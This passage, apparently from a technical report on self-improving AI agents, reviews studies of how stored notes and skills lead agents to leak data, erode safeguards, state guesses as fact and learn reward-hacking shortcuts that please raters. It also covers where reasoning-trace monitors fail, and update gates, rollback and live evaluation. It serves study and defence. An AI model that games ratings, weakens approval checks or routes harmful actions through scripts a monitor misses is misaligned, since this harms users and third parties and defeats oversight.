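Zhao and colleagues attribute the unsafe behaviour to stored experience that mostly describes how to get a task done and rarely when to stop. This is plausible, since an agent that learns from completed tasks collects few examples of holding back. But in the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, came mainly from a gain in ability. The stored examples helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed harmful tasks that it had previously failed at.

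Adding experience of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests. All of these tests used requests that were harmful in themselves, whereas the manager's request in April was dangerous only because of the rule.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more closely reproduces how a remark turns into a rule. The experiment ran 1,600 tasks with sixteen models in two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. In the first chat, a user made a questionable claim, such as that it is never right to discard belongings. In a second chat, the agent was asked neutral questions and had only its own notes from the first.

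Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. The January rule has the same fault if the manager meant only one report. Saving the claim also raised the failure rate by about 20 percentage points when later questions came from a different domain.

This comparison may overstate the effect of saving because the agents chose what to save, and a model that readily accepts a claim is probably more likely both to write it down and to repeat it. Newer models failed much less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 53% in OpenClaw, compared with 15% and 13% for GPT-6 Sol. But even in the later generations, the failure rate was more than twice as high when the agent had saved a note.

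Turning a conversation into notes seems in itself to make models more likely to agree with users' misconceptions. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models did this more with memory systems than with the plain chat history, and that extracting the memories added substantially to the problem. The effect isn't universal, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no such increase from user contexts in GPT 5.1.

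### How SEABench tests for misapplied rules

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) criticises earlier work for showing overall losses of safety without establishing that updates caused particular failures. The benchmark pairs each agent that updates itself with one that doesn't, and neither is under attack.

The agent is the personal assistant of a fictional woman, Alice Chen. It can access 89 files containing her emails, calendar, finances, health records and other data. The same facts appear in many tasks, but who may see them depends on the task. For example, her insurance number belongs on a medical form but not in a message about dinner.

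Each of the 48 task sequences has five learning tasks followed by five safety tests. During the learning tasks, the agent gets feedback from an LLM judge on how well it has completed the work, and it can try up to three times and update its persistent state. It never sees its safety scores. The researchers switch updates off for the safety tests, each of which has a solution that causes no harm.

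The sequences cover four areas of work and four kinds of harm:

- In a privacy violation, the agent gives out more information than the task and the recipient require.
- In a contextual boundary collapse, it carries information, permissions or rules into a setting where they don't apply.
- In a hallucination, it presents incomplete evidence as fact.
- In guardrail erosion, it weakens a safeguard such as asking for approval.

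The customer table sent to the supplier would count as a privacy violation, and the rule behind it as a boundary collapse. Each sequence also allows changes to only one of three kinds of persistent state. The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, which gave 240 safety tests for each kind:

| What the agent could change | Failed tests | Example of a stored rule | What happened later |
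|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | 93 (38.8%) | Always include full insurance identifiers in administrative work. | A message to a friend about dinner contained insurance and bank details. |
| Memory | 89 (37.1%) | Present reconstructed information confidently, without disclaimers. | A briefing listed commitments from a workshop that the agent had inferred. |
| Tools and skills | 134 (55.8%) | Hide booking references only when the caller switches this on. | A reply about a hiking trip included a version with the references visible. |

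In total, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), and the paired baselines failed none. The evolved agents were also more useful, completing 340 of the 720 test tasks compared with the baselines' 257. Their failure rate was 40.6% for privacy and 45.0% for each of the other three kinds of harm.

Tools and skills probably did worst because they turn a mistake into a procedure that the agent runs without reconsidering it. An agent that reads "always attach the table" in its notes can still notice that the recipient is a supplier, but it has less opportunity to do so when a script attaches the table.

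### Why the baseline never failed

The comparison between 43.9% and zero is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers selected tests that the baseline passed. For each sequence, they started with twelve candidate safety tests and kept five that the baseline had completed safely. A program then rewrote each of the five up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent failed and the baseline passed.

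Das and colleagues compare this search to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses, and warn that the cases they found may not be representative. The search is a reasonable way to find failures, but it pushed the baseline's failure rate towards zero and the evolved agents' rate up, so neither rate should be expected in ordinary use.

A fairer comparison includes every candidate that the search tried. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the baselines failed 833 (24.3%). From the published counts, we can work out how often the two agreed:

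| | Baseline safe | Baseline failed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent safe | 2,088 | 242 |
| Evolved agent failed | 514 | 591 |

More than half of the evolved agents' failures were on candidates that the baseline also failed. The evolved agents alone failed 514 candidates, and the baseline alone failed 242. Some of these 756 disagreements are ordinary variation between runs, but the two counts should be about equal if the updates had no effect. The difference of 272, or 7.9% of all candidates, is a better estimate of the net harm from the updates.

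Even 7.9 points is probably too high for ordinary use, because the search looked for cases where only the evolved agent failed. The researchers' statistical tests also give far too much certainty, because they treat each candidate as separate evidence, although up to six were versions of one test and ran against the same stored rules. Still, a ratio of more than two to one is hard to explain by chance alone, and the stored rules often match the failures closely.

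Some of the test requests are also less innocent than the manager's. In the dinner example, the request told the agent to include the insurance numbers and "the specific banking details", so Alice arguably authorised the disclosure. The baseline resisted the same request, so the rule probably made a difference. But such a test mainly measures whether an agent follows a bad instruction, and is weak evidence of whether it would disclose the data unasked.

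Kimi K2.5 was one of the models tested in the study, but it also rewrote the test requests and judged completion, safety and the cause of failures. This overlap doesn't seem to have helped Kimi, since it failed 60.8% of its tests, compared with 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna. It may even have put Kimi at a disadvantage, if requests written by Kimi are better at exposing its own weaknesses.

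In an audit, GPT 5.6 Sol also classified as safety failures 93.6% of the cases that the judge had. If that rate applies here, about 20 of the 316 failures are doubtful, too few to change the overall finding. The audit didn't check whether an update had caused each failure, which is harder to judge.

Das and colleagues point out that attributing a failure to one rule would require comparing the agent with one that differs only in that rule. A tester could easily do this for the office assistant by deleting the line about the customer table from a copy of its notes, then running the supplier request 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. If the assistant sends out the table in 15 runs with the line and in none without it, the rule almost certainly caused the failure.

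### Shortcuts that raise ratings

The customer table was useful to the manager in January, but an agent can also learn habits that please its users without helping them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which one kind of action had earned good ratings. They then gave seven models a new case where the same action would be wrong. In one case, a medical assistant whose history favoured reassurance told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model took the wrong action in any case.

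The researchers wrote these histories to mislead, so the results show that models will follow such a pattern, but not how often one forms. In a second experiment, they let the pattern develop while a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests, and they tested the agent after every ten. It behaved safely in every test through round 50, but much less safely at round 60. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

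The memory example from SEABench probably began in a similar way. The agent labelled its rule to leave out disclaimers as a lesson from a failed learning task. It had apparently learned that admitting missing evidence lowered its completion score.

Real users can give the same kind of feedback. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. Over three rounds of questions, DeepSeek V3.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 85% to 89% with this feedback and fell from 84% to 81% without it. The effect is small partly because the researchers had filled the memory with misleading entries from the start, which left little room for the rate to rise.

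The sales manager could teach her assistant such a shortcut without meaning to. Suppose she approves pages without warnings at once, but asks questions when a page says that one region's figures are provisional. The assistant might store "Leave out remarks about provisional figures". Its approval rate would go up, and she would make decisions based on numbers that later change.

A hidden score against the reference goal can detect this, but her ratings can't. If approvals rise from 70% to 90% while the share of correct pages falls from 80% to 65%, the assistant has learned to please her while getting more pages wrong.

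### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may show an agent applying a stored rule before the harm occurs. Das and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol label 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5, half of them from evolved agents, without seeing how the runs ended. The evolved agents kept unsupported claims in 69.6% of traces, compared with 43.3% for the baselines. In 39.2% of traces, they also overrode a safety limit they had recognised, compared with 20.8% for the baselines.

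The researchers then built a monitor that can stop an answer. A classifier first flags suspicious patterns in the labelled reasoning, and GPT 5.6 Sol reads the flagged traces to check whether the risk is still part of the agent's plan. On traces set aside for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

In these tests, 41% of the outputs were harmful, but the share would be far lower in an office. If 1% of 10,000 emails were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and also stop about 960 harmless ones, so a person would have to check roughly fourteen false alarms for every real one. That might be acceptable for emails to outside companies, but not for everything the assistant does.

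The monitor also did worst after changes to tools and skills, where SEABench found the most failures. It caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs after those changes, compared with 90.0% after changes to instructions and 88.9% after changes to memory. If a script attaches the customer table, the assistant may reason only that it should run the report script, which sounds harmless. A check of the outgoing email would still find the table.

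All these figures come from Kimi K2.5. The researchers couldn't use Grok 4.3 because its raw reasoning is encrypted. GPT 5.6 Luna provides only summaries of its reasoning. In those summaries, the share of unresolved risks was slightly lower for the evolved agents, at 27.6% against 29.6%, even though they had failed more tests. A company that uses a model with hidden reasoning would need the model's provider to run the monitor.

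### Evidence from deployed agents

None of the experiments described here measured harm to the users of a deployed agent. The users were simulated, and researchers wrote or selected the tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* comes closest to real use because it tests two frameworks that people run as personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, but it tests them in sandboxes with scripted conversations.

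Searching for failures also makes them look more common than they are. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that chat assistants let memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another in a median of 53% of cases, but it had searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused such failures, much as SEABench did. A vendor that wants a failure rate for its own customers would have to draw tasks at random from actual use.

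An incident counts as evidence of misevolution only if a record links the harm to a stored rule and the rule to the task that produced it. Chen and colleagues discuss the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but don't attribute it to self-evolution.

Such records are hard to get for harm like that in the sales example. The supplier has little reason to report that it received a useful customer list, and the manager may never open the attachment. If she does, she will probably see a careless mistake by the assistant and correct it, without learning that her own request in January caused it.

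## How to decide which updates an agent may keep

The best time to stop the rule about the customer table was January, before the assistant had used it. An update gate is a check that a proposed update must pass before it takes effect. For this rule, the gate could work as follows:

1. The assistant proposes "Sales reports: always attach the full customer table", and the harness holds the rule back.
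2. The gate makes two copies of the assistant's notes and adds the rule to one of them. It runs the assistant with each copy on the same test tasks, using a dummy mailbox.
3. It compares the results task by task.
4. It accepts the rule, narrows it, rejects it or sends it to a person.

| Test task | Old notes | With the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sales report for the manager's own meeting | Fails, no customer table | Passes |
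| Monthly summary for the regional team | Passes | Passes |
| Sales report for a supplier | Passes | Fails, discloses customers and prices |

Both sets of notes pass two tasks out of three, so comparing average scores would miss the leak. The gate could narrow the rule to "attach the table when the report is for the sales manager" and rerun the tests. It could also have the assistant ask her, "Should I attach the customer table to every sales report, or only to yours?" Her answer would supply the limit she left out of both requests.

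The gate catches the leak only if the tests include a supplier, and the manager didn't mention one in the feedback. A vendor can create such tests by taking the request behind an update and changing one detail at a time, such as the recipient. Somebody still has to decide the right result, but a company can write down once that suppliers may not see other customers' prices.

A gate can err by keeping a harmful update or rejecting a useful one. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) defines the harmful update rate as the share of accepted updates that lower held-out results by more than a set margin. It defines accepted-update precision as the share of accepted updates that improve results on the tasks they target without a measurable regression. Because both measures cover only accepted updates, a gate that accepts one good update and rejects all others gets a perfect score. An evaluator has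 to test the rejected updates too to find out how many were useful.

### How many runs certainty takes

Suppose an update raises the assistant's success rate from 80% to 85%. To detect this four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, the gate needs this many independent runs of each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the four-out-of-five requirement. A single lesson rarely gets close to 1,800 runs. With 20 runs of each version, the same test would miss the improvement more than nine times out of ten.

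Many systems keep any update that scores higher than the old version. But if both versions have a true success rate of 80%, the new one will score higher by chance in about 42% of comparisons that run each version 20 times.

Testing a lesson may take far fewer runs on the task it came from. A 5-point rise across all tasks could mean that the update completely fixes one task in twenty. If the assistant fails that task five times with the old notes and passes it five times with the new ones, the probability of such a clean split by luck is 1 in 252. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that the lesson works on that task, and most of the remaining effort goes into checking its effect on the other nineteen.

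### Running both versions on the same tasks

Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because hard tasks then count equally against each. Suppose the update fixes 8% of tasks and breaks 3%. Only those 11% help show which version is better, because the rest have the same result in both. A standard formula for paired results gives a requirement of about 340 tasks, or 680 runs across the two versions.

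Pairing saves more runs when the tasks differ more in difficulty. If every result were pure chance, with the same odds on every task, the versions would disagree on 29% of tasks, and the gate would again need about 900 runs of each. So pairing helps with 340 different office requests but not with 340 repeats of the September summary.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) bases its gate on these disagreements. It uses an exact McNemar test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates the probability that two equally good versions would produce a result at least as favourable to the new one. If the new skill repairs five tasks and breaks three, that probability is 36%, so the gate keeps the old skill. If it repairs eight and breaks none, the probability is 0.4%, so the new skill passes the test. The gate can also count each broken task more heavily than a repaired one, and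 it rejects any edit that breaks too large a share of the tasks the old skill solved.

The researchers compared this gate with the ordinary higher-score rule on five benchmarks with four models, using SkillOpt to propose the edits. With the gate, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of office questions, the share fell from 42.8% to zero. A gate could also avoid breaking tasks by rejecting every edit, so the final scores are better evidence. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations.

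### AgentDevel: each improvement as a release

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, applies the same idea to a whole development process. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent works through a set of development tasks and leaves traces. Scripts such as unit tests score the results where possible.
2. An LLM critic labels the visible symptoms of each failure, such as "invalid tool arguments". It sees the scoring criteria and the traces but not the agent's prompt or code, and it doesn't suggest repairs.
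3. The system writes and runs diagnostic scripts that count the symptoms and look for what triggers them.
4. It builds exactly one release candidate, with a statement of which symptoms the changes should fix.
5. It runs the candidate on the same tasks and lists every case that flips from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The candidate becomes the new version or is thrown away.

AgentDevel's changes may include code, so it automates the redevelopment pipeline and isn't a way for an agent to learn during use. Its gate would work equally well for changes to notes.

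With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, AgentDevel doubled the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 15% to 30% and raised it on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, from 54% to 73.5%. On WebArena, the score rose from 17% to 35.5% in one table and 34.2% in another. The StableToolBench log shows how the gate made its decisions. The last column below applies SAGE's coin-toss calculation to Zhang's counts:

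| Round | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Decision | Chance of a result this good from equal versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accepted | Far below 0.1% |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Rejected | 6% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | Accepted | 5.5% |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | Accepted | 14% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Accepted | 23% |

AgentDevel rejected round 3 because it broke 4% of the cases that had been working. A gate based only on the average would have accepted the round, since it repaired 14 more cases than it broke. A strict 5% test would also have rejected rounds 8 to 10, although together they repaired 19 cases and broke six. A strict gate can therefore reject small real gains that would add up over several rounds.

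On WebArena, 3.1% of passing cases started failing with the gate, compared with 14.8% without it. But the agent without the gate scored slightly higher on new tasks, 35.0% against 34.2%. The steadier version is probably still better for the sales manager, because she can learn to work around a known weakness more easily than around a summary that stops working in March.

A larger problem is that AgentDevel diagnoses failures and tests the repairs on the same tasks. The final version of the full system passed 78.5% of its WebArena development tasks but only 34.2% of the new ones. The flip counts come from the development tasks, so they don't show how often an accepted change caused failures on other tasks. Zhang also notes that the pipeline takes a lot of computing time, that the critic can share its model's biases, and that users have to set their own limit on regressions.

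### Many updates, many chances to be wrong

Even a strict gate will eventually accept a useless update if it tests enough of them. If an agent proposes 20 useless updates and the gate tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Requiring much stronger evidence for every update would prevent this, but it would also block most of the useful ones.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful. Its gate, TRUST, keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the new version does better on a task and falls when it does worse. If the threshold for acceptance is 20, an unacceptably bad update has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching it, so the gate can stop testing as soon as the score reaches 20. TRUST also requires more evidence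 when it reuses tasks from earlier rounds, since the agent may have adapted to them.

Across two models and three benchmarks, 45.59% of the updates that the higher-score rule accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the largest average gain, 24.84 percentage points. Its guarantee holds only if the correction for reused tasks is large enough, which the researchers have to assume. Future tasks must also resemble the test tasks, and the April report for the supplier didn't resemble anything from January.

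### What the safeguards in EvoPathBench missed

Lin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in their trading benchmark. They compared an open rule with one that required an improvement and checked for regressions, then tested every candidate skill, including those the rules had rejected, on held-out tasks.

| | Open | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
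| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved held-out results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Useful candidates selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Agreement between the gate's tests and held-out results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates but did not identify them more accurately. Their tests agreed with the held-out results only slightly more than half the time, as did the open rule's. If both rules were applied to the same useful candidates, the figures imply that the safeguarded rule accepted only about a quarter as many updates. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the stability comes mainly from accepting fewer updates.

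In a related comparison, safeguards still raised the gain over the baseline by 0.368 on similar tasks and 1.420 on shifted ones, and reduced forgetting. Proposing four candidates instead of one improved the best candidate by 0.496 but lowered the gain on shifted tasks by 1.463, probably because the candidate selected from a larger pool is more likely to have scored well on an unreliable test by luck. These differences have no confidence intervals, so their exact sizes matter less than their directions.

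### Checking a memory before storing it

Testing every lesson on hundreds of tasks is impractical, so some methods use a smaller test. Anchor, which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, tests each lesson on the decision that produced it. After a task, the model picks up to five important steps, judges whether each was good or bad, and writes a lesson about it. Anchor then recreates the context of that step and compares how likely the model is to choose each action with and without the lesson.

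Anchor stores a lesson only if it changes the likelihood of the agent's actions by enough and in the right direction. A lesson from a good step must make that step more likely, and a lesson from a bad step must make that step less likely or rank another action above it. Each check is quick because Anchor doesn't need to run the rest of the task.

An agent using Qwen3.5-27B completed 73.38% of 402 new tasks in the household game ALFWorld when it stored every lesson. Filtering out lessons with little effect raised this only to 74.88%. Also checking whether each lesson's effect was in the right direction raised it to 96.27%, with 41% fewer memories than storing every lesson. Evidently, many lessons pushed the model towards the mistake they were meant to prevent, or away from a good choice.

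Anchor would still have accepted the rule about the customer table, because attaching the table was right for the manager's meeting and the rule makes that choice more likely. The method checks whether a lesson would have helped in the situation it came from, but the harm occurred three months later with another recipient. It also needs a list of possible actions and the model's probabilities for them, which some commercial models don't provide.

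Janus, the method in *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), would have a better chance of catching the rule. When an update looks suspicious, Janus compares the old and new memory on a small set of tasks, including some at the boundary of what the memory covers. This raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points. A report for a supplier could be one of those boundary tasks, but a person or a program would first have to come up with it.

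### Undoing a bad update

Every gate will accept some bad updates, so a company also needs a way to remove them. Anthropic's memory stores, which hold the notes of its hosted agents, provide much of what is needed to do this. According to *Using agent memory*, each change to a memory creates a version that the agent can't alter. *Memory Versions* adds that each version records whether the change came from an agent's session, a person, an API key or an automated service.

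If the manager discovers the leak in April, the vendor can look up the version that introduced the rule, find the January session and read what she asked for. There is no single command for restoring a version, so the vendor retrieves the earlier text and writes it into the memory again. The vendor can also erase sensitive text from old versions while keeping the record of who changed what and when.

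Anthropic guarantees to keep each version for only 30 days, though it always keeps the most recent ones. A note that rarely changes may therefore have a longer history, but the January version of a note that the assistant edits every week could be gone by April. A company that wants to trace slow-acting mistakes should export the versions and keep the session traces for just as long.

Deleting the rule may not be enough, because by April the assistant could have written a script that attaches the table, and a dreaming run could have merged the rule into a general instruction about reports. Restoring all the notes to their January state would remove both, but also every good lesson learned since. Anthropic's event log records when an agent reads or writes a memory file, so the vendor could list the sessions that read the rule and review what they stored afterwards. This review is slow, and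 would be easier if the agent recorded which older lessons each new one relied on.

Limiting an update's scope makes this list shorter. A company can give each user a separate store and attach shared material as read-only, so the manager's assistant can't change how a colleague's assistant works. By default, though, an agent can write to every store it uses. An expiry date helps with lessons that go out of date. The note about contractors could carry a review date at the end of their contracts, when the assistant would ask whether the restriction still applies. It shouldn't delete the note automatically, because forgetting a restriction like this could cause a leak.

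None of this recalls an email. The vendor can restore the notes in minutes, but the supplier still knows what every customer pays.

### Learning live or testing first

AWS and Anthropic disagree about when agents should learn, and a central issue is how much a company can rely on undoing mistakes. AWS advises against changes at runtime, though it acknowledges that they produce faster feedback. Anthropic lets agents change their notes at runtime. Developers can review these changes, by default after the agent has made them.

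The case for learning live is strongest for personal corrections. The manager sends twelve summaries a year, so she will never produce the hundreds of results that a statistical gate needs. Her explanation that two recipients are contractors is also much better evidence than a small rise in a score.

The reason to test updates first is that feedback often misleads. Under the open rule in EvoPathBench, harmful updates were probably more common than useful ones. Testing first is also more practical when many customers share a skill, because their work provides enough runs to test it properly.

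Whether an agent should learn live or wait for an offline test depends on how much work its correct notes save and how much its harmful ones cause. For a rough calculation, suppose that nine out of ten live notes are correct, and that testing a note offline first means one more wrong summary, which takes the manager 60 minutes to correct. Ten live notes then save 540 minutes and include one harmful note. Learning live is better if that note causes less than nine hours of work before somebody removes it. Nine hours is far more than a badly formatted page would take up, but far less than a leaked price list would.

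This suggests treating updates differently according to the damage they could do. A note about layout can take effect at once in the manager's own store. An update that adds a recipient, a kind of data or a permission should wait until it passes a test or a person approves it. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, since "always attach the full customer table" reads like a note about layout. So the gate should sort updates by what the assistant does in a test run with the update applied, such as which files it opens and who it sends them to, rather than by their wording.

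## Evaluating the agent while it is in use

An update gate can test only the situations somebody has thought of, so some harmful updates will pass. A sound update can also become harmful later, for example when the finance team moves a file or the model's provider changes the model. A company therefore has to keep evaluating its agents during ordinary work and needs a plan for acting on the results.

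### Four steps and three layers

Xia and colleagues propose such a plan, which they now call evaluation-driven development and operations, or EDDOps. Its process model has four steps, and the results of the last one feed back into the others:

1. Define an evaluation plan. Developers turn the users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design into a list of things to test. They rank these by how severe a failure would be, how sensitive the field is and how much risk the people involved will tolerate.
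2. Develop test cases. These come from public benchmarks, specialists in the field and earlier failures. A language model can generate cases for rare situations.
3. Evaluate the agent offline and online. Offline evaluation uses prepared tests, and online evaluation uses real work. Both examine the final result and intermediate products such as plans and retrieved documents.
4. Analyse and improve. Some results lead to a change in the running agent, while others send developers back to its architecture, its safeguards or the model.

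The reference architecture divides this work among three layers. The supply chain layer covers development before release and includes a repository of test cases, past results and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The agent layer contains the agent, including its planning, tools, guardrails and memory. The operation layer contains the human and AI evaluators, along with the infrastructure that logs runs, checks for anomalies and passes results to the other two layers.

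Much of this is already common in industry. In the literature review behind the proposal, 22 of the 27 industry sources used evaluation results to improve the agent, compared with 39 of the 134 academic sources. The proposal's main contribution is to specify where each kind of result should be used.

### One leak through the process

In April, the office assistant followed a rule it had stored in January and emailed a supplier a report with every customer's name and prices. Suppose an LLM judge reads the trace of that run and flags the attachment. Under the process model, an evaluator that finds a systematic fault, such as a tool that keeps failing, may adjust the agent directly. The evaluator passes ambiguous, high-risk or low-confidence results to a person. Disclosing this data to another company is high-risk, so a reviewer reads the trace and finds the January rule.

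The same finding can then lead to three responses:

| Response | What changes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime adjustment | The reviewer removes the rule, and the harness holds emails with price data until the manager approves them. | The same day |
| New test case | Developers add the supplier's request to the test suite, with variants for other outside recipients. | Before the next release |
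| Redesign | Developers change the memory system so that every stored rule has to name the recipients it covers. | In a later release |

The evaluation plan changes too. Reports to outside companies move up the list of risks, so evaluators read more of them.

Xia and colleagues leave the hardest decisions to whoever applies the model: how many leaks justify a redesign, and how confident an automated evaluator must be before it changes an agent by itself. They warn that frequent adjustments can make an agent unstable.

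In one of their examples of a runtime improvement, a user explains, "I meant 'quarterly' instead of 'monthly'", and the agent stores the correction and applies it to future responses. The stored correction is the same kind of update as the rule about the customer table, so runtime adjustments need the same gate as lessons the agent writes for itself.

### How well tested the proposal is

The researchers applied the process to an assistant for Australian tax professionals, which searches the tax office's guidance and drafts advice. Tax specialists helped write cases about deductions and cross-border income. The evaluation revealed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, and the developers changed the retrieval process and tightened its guardrails.

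But the researchers took part mainly before release. They ran pilot tests in a simulated environment and didn't measure how much the assistant improved. They left the online half of the process, which matters most for an agent that keeps learning, largely untested.

They evaluated the architecture on paper, by comparing it with two earlier designs that Lu had co-written and arguing that it met ISO/IEC 25010, a standard list of software qualities. This is a reasonable check for missing components, but it provides no evidence that a company using the architecture would find failures sooner.

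In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) built a later version on Amazon's AgentCore service, with six agents for personnel and compliance questions. A registry records each agent's status, and an agent can move from draft to approved to published only if its scores meet fixed limits. In the design, the service scores a sample of live traffic and re-evaluates any agent whose last evaluation is more than seven days old. An agent that falls below the limits loses its published status.

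The trial was small and partly simulated. The agents worked with invented data, and each answered five prompts in the first evaluation. An agent that answered all five correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers tested the seven-day rule by backdating timestamps. They also list one agent as passing with a correctness score of 0.80, although the passing threshold was 0.90.

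Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the 0.70 threshold, but only 0.22 in longer conversations. A company that tested only single questions would have released an agent that was unhelpful in longer conversations.

The registry's example record includes the agent's model, version and tools but not its notes. If the office assistant stores a bad lesson the day after an evaluation, its record still looks valid for another week. The next evaluation will cover the lesson only if that evaluation loads the assistant's current notes.

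Neither Kang and Wang nor Xia and colleagues compare their approach with ordinary practice. A vendor could make this comparison by randomly assigning half of its customers' agents to the new process and leaving the rest under its usual testing. An independent team would have to look for failures in both halves, because better monitoring can increase the number of failures found even if no more occur.

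### Reading a sample of traces

Agents fail in more varied ways than ordinary software, according to *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), so operators need to see more of what happens inside them. A crash alarm would have missed the supplier email because every tool worked as intended, but the trace of that run would show the attached customer table.

Reading every trace is expensive, so evaluators usually sample them. Suppose the vendor reads 5% of runs at random, and its judge detects 80% of the faults in those runs. Each faulty run then has a 4% chance of being found. If a new release causes 500 faulty runs a day, the vendor will find about 20 on the first day. But if a note in one customer's memory spoils one summary a month, the chance of finding any of the spoiled summaries within a year is only 1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%.

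Random samples are therefore good at finding common faults but often miss bad lessons in private notes. The vendor is more likely to catch these if it also reads every run that sends a file outside the company, and the first few runs that load a new note. It would then have read the supplier email in April, though probably after the assistant had sent it. The judge could still have missed the leak if its criteria didn't mention customer prices.

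Reading traces also intrudes on people's privacy. A reviewer at the vendor who opens the April trace sees the same names and prices that the supplier should never have received. The trace may also contain emails from colleagues and customers who don't use the assistant and don't know that anyone reads its logs.

Deleting all names before the review would hide the fault. Replacing each name with a label such as "customer 14" keeps the fault visible, although the prices may still identify a large customer. The company could instead run the judge on its own systems and send the vendor only the verdict. That protects the data better but gives the vendor's engineers little information for finding the cause.

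### Corrections from users, and silence

User corrections can reveal preferences that no evaluator knew about, such as the manager's wish to leave out customer names. AWS recommends collecting feedback on single actions, whole tasks and whole sessions. That would help here, because a "thank you" at the end of a session could be for the quick reply rather than the attachment.

A correction arrives only after the agent has made a mistake, and for a monthly task the next chance to notice one is a month away. The number of corrections is also a poor measure of quality, because it depends on the user as well as the agent:

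correction rate = error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose that in September 20% of the assistant's pages contain an error. The manager notices half of the errors and corrects 80% of those, so she corrects 8% of pages. By March she trusts the assistant and notices only 20% of its errors, though she still corrects 80% of the ones she notices. If the error rate has risen to 30%, she now corrects only 4.8% of pages, and a dashboard of corrections would show an improvement even though the assistant makes more errors.

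If a user says nothing about a page, it could be that the page was right, that she didn't read it or that she fixed it herself. The vendor can detect some silent corrections by comparing the assistant's drafts with what she sends. If she asks for fewer summaries than before, she may have given up on the assistant. To estimate how many errors she overlooks, somebody has to check a random sample of pages closely, including pages she approved.

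Even a careful user can report only the harm she sees. The customers whose prices were emailed to the supplier don't use the assistant, so they have no feedback button and may never find out.

### Probe tasks and drift alarms

A probe task is a fixed request that the vendor repeats over time and whose correct result is known. AWS warns that agents "degrade quietly when no one is watching" and recommends regularly comparing them with "golden-path" examples of the desired behaviour.

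For the office assistant, the vendor could load the current notes into a read-only copy every week, connect it to a dummy mailbox and request a sales summary, a holiday rota and a report for a supplier. Running the same tasks with empty notes helps to find the cause of a change:

| Result with her notes | Result with empty notes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | A stored note |
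| Worse | Worse | The model, the tools or the harness |
| Unchanged | Worse | A change to the model or tools that her notes happen to offset |

A weekly probe that included a supplier could have exposed the January rule within seven days, almost three months before the leak. But probes can't detect faults in situations they don't include. They also go out of date. If a probe's expected answer still comes from finance's old file, an assistant that has correctly switched to the new one will appear to fail.

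A drift alarm goes off when results move too far from their usual level. Suppose the assistant normally passes 90% of its probe runs. The vendor runs 20 independent probes a week and sets the alarm to go off at 15 passes or fewer:

| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, no change | 4% | 23 weeks |
| 85% | 17% | 6 weeks |
| 70% | 76% | 1.3 weeks |

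The alarm detects a large drop quickly and a small one slowly. With 1,000 customers, it also raises about 43 false alarms a week. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms but delay detection. Adding up small shortfalls over several weeks, a method called a cumulative sum, detects a slow decline sooner. The vendor should measure the shortfall from a fixed starting level, because an alarm that compares each week with the one before may never go off if the assistant gets only slightly worse each week.

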